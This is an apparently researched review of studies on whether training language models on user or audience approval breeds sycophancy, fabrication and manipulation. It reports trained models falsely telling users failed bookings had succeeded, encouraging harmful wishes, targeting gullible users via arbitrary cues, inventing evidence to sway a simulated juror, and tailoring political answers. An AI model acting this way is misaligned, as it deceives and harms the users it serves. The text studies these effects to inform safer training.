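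In the first of two studies with people, 200 Americans each discussed three policy proposals with one of the assistants. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated their assistant on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the other assistants scored than the accuracy-first one, after statistical adjustment.

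| Assistant | Right answer after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the accuracy-first assistant less than the default, by about half a point. But neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the default on any rating. With about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed a small difference, though satisfaction was, if anything, lower for the sycophantic versions.

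The default assistant may already have been agreeable enough. In one test, where 50% would be neutral, it took the user's side 71.7% of the time, while the accuracy-first assistant did so 54.8% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%. People seem to have rated an assistant lower for being less agreeable than the default, but no higher for being more agreeable.

The study does not show that people prefer false answers, because its accuracy figures come from factual questions and its ratings come from discussions of policy, where an assistant can disagree with someone without either being wrong. Naveed and Fain also changed tone and agreement together, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first assistant disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Or they may have disliked being made to doubt their opinions. People left 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first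 assistant less confident in their opinion, compared with 3.6% for the default.

Lower ratings did not lead to shorter conversations. Participants exchanged about 3.6 messages per topic with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.4 with the default, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that counted only messages would have missed the penalty in the ratings. However, these participants were paid to complete a set task, while real users can leave whenever they want.

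In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails each and revised them with feedback from one of the assistants. The emails ended up about equally good whichever assistant people used, even though those with the accuracy-first assistant added more words than those with the mildly sycophantic one. An assistant that pushes back is less pleasant to use, and for a short complaint email it may bring little benefit in return. The result could be different for a harder task, where a missed mistake matters more.

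#### Advice about personal conflicts

A larger study found a similar penalty for disagreement when people talked about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked with an AI model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

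Participants rated the affirming responses 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments where they were told they were judging an AI system, they were also 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. They became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined conflicts, which had an outside judgement for comparison, they gave higher ratings to the advice that most people on the forum would have considered wrong.

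In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This had no clear effect on how people rated its quality, which makes it more likely that they were responding to the affirmation itself. But a warm reply can still disapprove, so the experiment can't show whether a more tactful argument would have won people over.

The researchers left neutral replies out of the experiments because they found that people often took them as approval. They also set up the affirming model in the live conversations to affirm users about as often as leading commercial systems do. In effect, both Cheng and colleagues and Naveed and Fain compared an ordinarily agreeable assistant with a more critical one, and the critical one did worse in both cases. Only Naveed and Fain tested an assistant that was more sycophantic than usual, and they found that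 the extra sycophancy brought no further gain.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had people judge responses with five degrees of validation. Trust and perceived competence rose with validation at first and then fell. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

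These results are compatible if the sycophantic assistant in that experiment was no more extreme than the default that Naveed and Fain used. The rating method may also matter. Participants who tried all three assistants could compare them directly, while those who rated only one had to judge it against whatever they were used to. A developer who tests models side by side might therefore find a stronger preference for flattery than one who collects ratings of single responses.

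### When approval penalises correction

The evidence that approval penalises an assistant for disagreeing is fairly strong for personal and political conversations, but weaker when the assistant is correcting a factual mistake. In those cases, the reward seems to depend on how good the correction is and whether the judge can tell who is right. When the misconception is easy to recognise, judges usually prefer an explained correction to a persuasive falsehood, but they can still prefer the falsehood to a curt correction. This fits with the finding that the reward models Shapira and colleagues tested favoured the truth on most factual prompts, though the people who supplied the models' training data were often not the people who had asked the questions.

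None of these experiments randomly showed people with a false factual belief a response that either endorsed or corrected it, then recorded whether they pressed thumbs-up. A company with a popular assistant could do this with harmless trivia. It would need to match the two responses for length, warmth and detail, compare the ratings separately for each belief, and tell participants the right answer afterwards. It could then score the same responses with its own reward model to see whether the reward used to train the assistant shows the same gap between endorsements and corrections as the users' ratings.

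Training on user approval can make extra sycophancy more common, despite the finding that it earns no higher ratings. Suppose a model corrects the user 40% of the time, agrees mildly 50% of the time and agrees extravagantly 10% of the time. Both kinds of agreement score 0.6 points more than a correction. Training at a pressure of 2 cuts corrections to 17% and raises mild agreement to 69%. Extravagant agreement also rises, to 14%, because it still scores higher than a correction.

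Yu and Rau's results suggest that people somewhat dislike extravagant agreement. If it therefore scores only 0.3 points more than a correction, it falls to 8%, but corrections still fall to 18%. These scores are invented, and nobody knows how a five-point satisfaction rating would translate into them. They illustrate how users' distaste for fawning can limit extravagant agreement without making an assistant more likely to correct them.

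## What models do after training on audience approval

The reward gap predicts which way training should push a model, but testing that prediction requires training models. El and Zou (2025), two Stanford researchers, ran the experiment closest to the politicians' situation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained language models to write campaign statements and news posts that an audience would choose over a competing version, then counted how often the models made things up. Most of the models did so more often after training, but one did so clearly less often.

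### Competing for twenty simulated voters

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. El and Zou instructed them to win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the source.

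Training had three steps.

1. The model wrote two messages from the same source.
2. Twenty simulated people read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played all twenty from short character sketches. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.
3. The researchers trained the model further on the message that most of the twenty chose. In a second version, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts.

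The trained and untrained models then wrote from 1,024 new sources per task. The simulated audience mostly preferred the trained models, though by modest margins. With text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5% of social media contests and 53.0% of elections. Llama won 52.4% and 54.9%, respectively.

GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages in which it found each one.

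| Harm and task | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winners and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation, social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Disinformation, elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation, elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language, elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
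| Populist language, elections | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Misrepresentation, sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation, sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Unsafe encouragement, social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

After training, Qwen's disinformation rate on social media had nearly tripled and Llama's had fallen by more than a quarter, leaving both at about 5%. The articles and the audience were the same, but the two models write different drafts, so the differences between winning and losing drafts can vary by model.

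The paper's abstract gives Qwen's increase as 188.6% but leaves out Llama's decrease. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the other two figures come from Qwen trained without it. That version of Qwen gained only 2.4 points. For the Llama model that gained 4.9 points, the increase in disinformation was slightly larger, at 26.2%, and the increase in populist rhetoric was smaller, at 8.5%. The abstract's sales figures both come from Llama, but the gain is from one training method and the harm from the other.

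Large percentage increases are also easy to get from low starting rates. Qwen's 188.6% is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which is too large to be luck. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is from about 23 sales pitches to 27. In the elections, Qwen went from about 58 statements with disinformation to 74, and Llama from 52 to 66. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five or six for each model. Since both models moved in the same direction, some of the increase is probably real. The margins El and Zou report measure how much the results varied over three runs of the check, so they don't include variation from which candidates were in the sample.

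### What counted as disinformation

One of the articles reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The model trained with text feedback wrote that the bombing had killed 80. El and Zou present this as an example of disinformation and argue that small changes to a death toll matter in crisis reporting.

They had asked GPT-4o whether the message introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that the prompt did not contain. The post fails this test because the model had no basis for the number 80. But "at least 78" is compatible with 80, and a person might round the figure that way without meaning to deceive. A post that added a correct figure from the model's general knowledge would also fail, while one that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would pass if it contained no new numbers.

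The rates in the table are therefore rates of unsupported numbers, a narrower measure than falsehood. The research on politicians instead rated the website behind a link. The check for populist language looked for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a candidate can use without saying anything untrue.

People reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 messages for each kind of harm. They mostly agreed with them, but 20 messages are too few to measure GPT-4o's errors on harms that occur in 2% to 8% of posts.

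### Whether the invented numbers won the votes

El and Zou found that approval and harm usually rose together, with a strong correlation in eight of ten cases. Each case covers one model and one kind of harm, with only three versions of the model to compare. They do not report whether messages with invented numbers beat messages without them, which would measure the reward gap in this experiment.

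Invented numbers can explain at most about a third of Qwen's 7.5-point gain in win rate on social media. They appeared in 4.79% of posts. If all of those posts had won their contests, rather than the half expected of ordinary posts, the win rate would have risen by about 2.4 points. The rest of the gain must have come from something else in the writing.

The training method also limits how much the audience could have directly favoured invented numbers. If 1.66% of drafts contain an invented number, about 3.3% of pairs include at least one such draft. Even an audience that always chose the draft with the invented number could therefore only have doubled the share of such drafts in the training examples. Qwen's rate more than doubled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The model may have picked up a more specific, newsy style and made more mistakes as a result, or the extra training may have made it less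 accurate for reasons unrelated to approval. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would help separate these explanations.

The simulated readers also saw only the two posts, not the article, so they could not have noticed that a number was wrong. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish fabrication. Readers of a post about a distant bombing usually know no more than the simulated readers did, but a candidate's constituents may well know more.

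#### Testing the audience

The researchers tested one result on people by showing them 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one pitch by the untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. Only 38 people made these choices, so the evidence is weaker than 925 separate opinions would be, but the simulated customers' preferences seem to have been a good guide to real people's.

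This doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 trained pitches would have misdescribed its product, and participants never saw the original descriptions. El and Zou didn't run this test for campaign statements or news posts.

A simulated audience may not do as well on social media. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared 1.17 million real answers from three platforms with answers that language models wrote to attract engagement. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real engagement was associated more with emotion and vivid expression, and slightly less with explicit reasoning. If GPT-4o-mini also favors evidence when it simulates a reader, it may have rewarded precise-looking numbers more than people would.

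The results also changed when El and Zou replaced the character sketches with demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man in a city with little education and a low income. The trained models still won more contests, and populist language rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%. But average disinformation in elections did not change, and disinformation on social media rose only for Qwen with text feedback. So the models could win over this audience without inventing more numbers. The increases in populism and misrepresentation are more dependable than the increase in disinformation, the measure most relevant to the comparison with politicians' unreliable links.

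### Stronger training on a simulated juror

Nobody seems to have published a replication of El and Zou's experiment. The closest follow-up is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models to change a listener's mind. The model played the prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and another model played a juror. The prosecutor's reward, calculated after three exchanges, was almost entirely the increase in the juror's belief that the accused should be convicted.

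Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes made-up evidence easier to identify. If a prosecutor refers to a witness who isn't on the list, that witness is made up, whether or not the message contains a number.

When a juror started with a 10% belief in conviction, Qwen3-8B raised that belief by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Over those steps, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues had them sell house viewings or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

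Wei and colleagues also compared tactics across 8,800 games, controlling for the strength of each case and the instructions they gave the model. Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift in the juror's belief. So were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. This is closer to a measured reward for falsehood than anything El and Zou provide, but it is a correlation, the juror is again a language model, and that same model determined what counted as a fabrication.

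Training made the models worse at telling evidence from invention, so not all of these inventions were lies. When the researchers asked the models whether claims they had invented were accurate facts about the case, the models accepted more of the same claims as training went on. They also made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor. When the prompt listed the forbidden tactics, the models used fewer of them at first but returned to them as training continued. El and Zou's models also had instructions to stay faithful to their sources.

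### Persuasion and accuracy with human audiences

Much stronger evidence about people comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to persuade them of a given position. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 0-to-100 scale. They also had a model with web access rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

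The researchers tried two ways of using human reactions to make models more persuasive. In best-of-N selection, a reward model chose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn, picking the one it predicted would change the person's belief most. In the second method, they trained a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier study. The table shows the results for two Llama models and for a separate test in which the researchers told the larger one to make up information.

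| Method | Change in persuasion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling the model to fabricate | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

Choosing replies for their effect on people made the models about a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Imitating successful conversations, which is closer to what El and Zou did, made them more accurate. This may be because many of those conversations came from larger, more accurate models, while El and Zou's models learned only from their own drafts. Training on what worked with an audience can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on where the examples come from.

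The models persuaded people by packing in facts and evidence, and models that made more factual claims got more of them wrong. The false claims themselves do not seem to have helped. Telling a model to fabricate made it no more persuasive, and across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that inaccuracy was more likely a byproduct. When every setting was chosen to maximize persuasion, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

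If errors are a byproduct of making many claims, a better-informed model should be able to persuade without them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave the most effective instructions from that study to a newer model, GPT-5.6, and had it talk with 1,500 British adults. It made about 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study. Of its claims, 95.7% were accurate, compared with 62% for GPT-4o under the same kind of instructions in the earlier study. The newer model made more claims but fewer inaccurate ones per message, roughly 0.09 compared with 0.13. It also moved people's opinions by 12.6 points, on issues chosen because opinions on them had shifted easily before.

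The result shows that a model can persuade people without becoming less accurate, and that error rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current models. But the model was following instructions, and nobody had trained it on the participants' reactions, so we can't conclude that newer models would stay accurate after training like El and Zou's.

Policy debates may be an easy case for honest persuasion, because there is usually true evidence on both sides. It is harder to argue honestly for something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested models that argued for conspiracy theories. In conversations where a model did try to persuade, telling it to use only accurate information cut its effect to 64% of the usual size. Making up claims apparently helped when the facts were against the model. The remaining effect came from true statements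 that the model selected or arranged to mislead, which checking each claim separately would not catch.

#### Training that does not make a model more persuasive

Training on human reactions does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts from several versions of a Llama model that had first been trained on conspiracy websites. Further training on persuasive arguments made the texts more persuasive. Then training the model to prefer the arguments that had changed people's minds most produced no measurable further gain. Hackenburg's study found the reverse, with the reward model helping and imitation not. The two studies used different data and formats, so it is hard to say which result a company should expect.

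Training a chatbot too hard on predicted approval can make it less engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging reply, and the developers also used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. For the other, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's about 71% of the time, but the time or effort that active users put into the product fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

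Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Some general abilities declined. The last version before the public launch scored 79.5% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.6% for Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size. On difficult mathematics, it scored 50.5%, compared with Llama's 68.0%. These tests are weak evidence of whether a character tells its users the truth, and the scores predate the training on public conversations.

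### A campaign writer and an assistant

A model that writes for a campaign and an assistant that answers questions may both learn from approval, but they earn it differently. Suppose a user believes that a four-day working week always reduces output. A model told to promote the policy is rewarded for changing the user's mind, and might invent a study that found no loss. An assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings may get a better rating for agreeing, and might invent a study that supports the user's belief. We therefore can't use an increase in fabrication in El and Zou's experiment to estimate how often an assistant will endorse a false belief.

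*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) provides the closest evidence for assistants. It reports that training on feedback from simulated biased users made models more dishonest, even though the training data contained no deliberately harmful examples. This setup is closer to an assistant's situation than a contest for votes is, but it has the same weakness as El and Zou's study, because no real person gave the feedback.

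The byproduct explanation probably does carry over. Tests of Anthropic's reward model suggested that people reward detail. An assistant trained on their approval may learn to add dates, figures and references, and some of these will be wrong even if no user rewarded a mistake. Tests for sycophancy would miss these errors, because the wrong details need not agree with anything the user believes. Developers who train on approval should therefore also count unsupported details in answers to neutral questions.

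Users don't reliably catch such mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers assigned assistants answers to argue for, some true and some false. Participants accepted the false answers slightly more often than the true ones. Some users will discover a mistake when they act on the answer, but if that happens a week later, it is too late to affect their rating.

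People also use assistants to write speeches and advertisements, but the approval then usually comes from the person who requested the text rather than from its audience. In El and Zou's experiment, voters judged the campaign statement. When a candidate's aide asks an assistant for one, the aide rates it, and probably knows enough about the candidate to catch an invented fact that a voter would miss, though some aides will be happy to leave it in. The incentive becomes much more like the politicians' if the campaign trains a model directly on likes, donations or votes. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to do this with election material but accepted their sales and social media tasks, and a campaign that uses an open model needs no company's permission.

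## Whether differences between audiences carry over to AI systems

A legislator's post goes to both supporters and opponents, and whether it gets more attention for including a low-credibility link depends on the legislator's party and the platform. An assistant answers people one at a time, so it can agree with one user and correct another who makes the same mistake. The behavior it learns from user approval depends partly on whether it can tell these users apart.

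### One answer for everyone, or one for each kind of user

Suppose a model endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers before training. Among users who hold the belief, 30% reward agreement and score an endorsement 0.5 points above a correction. The other 70% score it 0.5 points below. If the developer trains on the average score, the reward gap is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2. At an optimisation pressure of 4, the formula for idealised RLHF gives an endorsement rate of about 10% for both groups. If the model can recognise which group a user belongs to, training makes it endorse the belief more often to users who reward agreement and less often to the others.

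| Users | Reward gap | Endorsement rate, trained on the average | Endorsement rate, if the model can tell users apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% who reward agreement | +0.5 | 10% | 65% |
| 70% who penalise it | −0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| Everyone | −0.2 | 10% | 22% |

The personalised model, which recognises users, makes false endorsements more than twice as often as the pooled model, even though it gives most people more accurate answers. Its average approval is 0.09 points higher than that of a model that always corrects the mistake, while the pooled model's is 0.02 points lower. An A/B test that measured only approval would therefore favour the personalised model.

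The example assumes that the model initially endorses the belief in 20% of its answers to both kinds of user, that users of the same kind react alike, and that the model never mistakes one kind for the other. Real user profiles are less reliable. If the model identified users correctly 80% of the time, it would endorse the belief in about 25% of its answers to people who reward agreement and 10% of its answers to everyone else, or 14% overall.

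The result also depends on the size of each group. If 70% of users rewarded agreement and 30% penalised it, the pooled model would endorse the false belief 36% of the time for everyone. A model that could tell the two groups apart would still endorse it only 3% of the time for the 30% who want corrections. Personalisation can therefore protect these users from the majority's preference for agreement, although it would raise the overall rate of false endorsement to 46%.

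A model can flatter opposite sides without a stored profile of each user, because people often reveal their opinions in their questions. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can reward both agreement with a belief and agreement with its opposite. A reward model can then learn to reward agreement in general, even from data that cover both sides of an issue. A politician would find it harder to flatter both sides in public, where both can read the same post.

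#### Different groups of raters

Some evidence suggests that the reward for agreement varies between groups of raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The last column covers claims about morals or relationships that the researchers' AI grader rated invalid.

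| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public leaderboard | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers for Anthropic | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Leaderboard visitors strongly favoured validation of these invalid claims, while the annotators in five countries leaned slightly towards pushback. The collections also differ in their questions, responses and instructions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the people. Still, a developer who switched collections could change how the model treats mistaken users, and possibly even whether training pushes it towards validation or pushback.

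In all three collections, ties were the most common outcome, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally teach models to flatter them. But they add that a model could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward from data in which the user is usually right.

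### Training on users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to treat different users differently. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already behaved safely in nearly all of their scenarios. In each round of training, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

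The conversations covered four situations, with about 128,000 different openings in total.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to keep drinking | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
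| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from the pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised watching the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

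The booking test is the clearest case of a reward for falsehood. The booking software always failed, and users couldn't see the error message. They tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. The model didn't need to identify gullible users, because no user could check.

In the political test, the users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right. Agreement with them was already common before training and became more common after it. The researchers assumed that all of these users rewarded agreement, so the result can't show whether one side rewards it more. The test also covered opinions, not only facts. In one example, the user worries that schools neglect handwriting and mental arithmetic in the rush to digitise, and a model can agree with that without making a false claim.

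#### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward harmful advice in a therapy-like conversation, so they repeated that test with a mix of users. Some rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes, and the rest gave good ratings to sound advice. The model also received a short memory of each user. These memories described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

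Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This may be because, in the idealised formula, training adjusts the answers to each prompt separately. The memory is part of the prompt, so the other 98% of users hardly affect how the model answers when the memory describes someone as gullible.

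Average results can hide how a model treats a small group of users. If only 2% of users in the earlier example rewarded agreement, the pooled model would endorse the false belief 3.5% of the time. A model that recognised those users would endorse it 65% of the time with them, but only 4.5% of the time overall. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that a model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

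They also tested whether the model depended on being told that a user was gullible. Half of the users in these tests were susceptible.

- When the only difference in the memory was the user's favourite colour, the model learned to manipulate people who liked red and not those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with the descriptions of gullibility.
- Without a memory, and with only subtle hints in the user's message, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed after two.
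- When susceptible and other users opened with identical messages, it had to rely on how they continued. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

The result with colours matters most for personalised assistants. Any detail about users that correlates with how they rate answers could become a cue, even if it has nothing to do with gullibility. Age, religion or party could work the same way, but only if ratings differ between those groups. Colour matched susceptibility perfectly in the experiment, which no real trait would do.

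#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tested two kinds of safeguard against the harmful behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round had little effect on it, even when that training made up 75% of the data, but did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking test, though, this filtering stopped the model from lying but led it to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

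When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. The written reasoning is therefore a poor warning sign, though it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Problematic behaviour also rose in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harmful answers. The results show that training can find a susceptible minority, but the experiments didn't measure how large that minority is or how clearly a real user's profile would show that they belong to it. Real ratings are also rare. If susceptible people made up 2% of users and gave hearts as rarely as Meta's users did, they would give about 20,000 hearts per billion messages. That might be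 enough for a very popular service but not a small one.

### What profiles do to existing models

In later research on existing models, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that user profiles built from earlier conversations were associated with further increases in agreement. But a profile did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building one, and context about the user did not increase it in GPT-5.1.

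Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people, designing each message to lead a model to agree with the person. The models answered the same messages with and without personal information. An AI grader checked for *inappropriate agreement*, which means accepting a claim the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of the 299 responses checked.

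| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| A profile of a different person | Little change |
| A long conversation containing personal material, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science, mathematics and coding | −1.45 |
| The right profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
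| The right profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |

A profile had little effect on inappropriate agreement unless it matched the user, so simply adding a biography wasn't the cause. Conversations increased such agreement even when they were with a different person. The profile's effect weakened when a long conversation separated it from the message, so a test that puts the profile right before the question may overstate its effect in products where it appears earlier.

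All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when they saw the right profile, but the increase was only 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The small increase for Claude 4.6 Opus means that a developer can build a model that hardly responds to this kind of information, although the experiment doesn't show what made some models resistant.

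The models also agreed inappropriately more often when a user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed very open to it. In the collections of human choices, the preference for validating responses was also stronger when the user seemed less open, so models agree more in the conversations where agreement is more likely to earn approval. Training on approval would produce this pattern, but a model could also have learned it from ordinary text, since people argue less with someone who won't listen.

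These results show that current methods of personalisation can increase agreement without further training, but not what the companies trained on. Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can teach a model which users to target. A company that trained on ratings from conversations with memory switched on might get both effects. The size of either effect in ordinary use is unknown, because both studies used invented users.

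Agreeing with people is also different from persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation increased a model's persuasiveness less than further training or better instructions did. A user's profile may be more useful for finding out what they already believe than for changing their beliefs.

### Answers that change with the user's politics

Models adjust political answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. They focused on the 500 questions where the parties differed most.

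| Who was asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

By the researchers' main measure, the models moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat, though each ended up with mostly their own party's answers. The models started close to the Democratic answers and had much less room to move that way, so the gap doesn't mean that they flatter Republicans eight times as much. They also seemed to assume a liberal audience by default. When nobody identified themselves, the models predicted 75% of the time that the person wanted the answer Democrats prefer.

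Users may also reveal their politics indirectly. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered statements typical of Republicans or Democrats into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT tailored its answers to the politics it had inferred. Without these statements, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

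In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items on policy with a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A model that responded strongly to opinions did not necessarily respond to descriptions of the user's political type, and the two together usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Developers who test only how a model reacts to "I think taxes are too high" could therefore miss how it reacts to a profile that identifies the user as a conservative.

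Giving the model an ideological role of its own changed its starting position but had little effect on how far the user could move it. These three studies measured opinions and emphasis, not false claims.

### Whether Democrats and Republicans rate corrections differently

To find out whether the reward for falsehood depends on party, researchers would need to compare how Democrats and Republicans with false beliefs rate responses that endorse those beliefs and equally good responses that correct them. They would also need to include false beliefs that appeal to each side, or they might mistake a difference between the beliefs for a difference between the people. Each of the closest studies measures only part of this.

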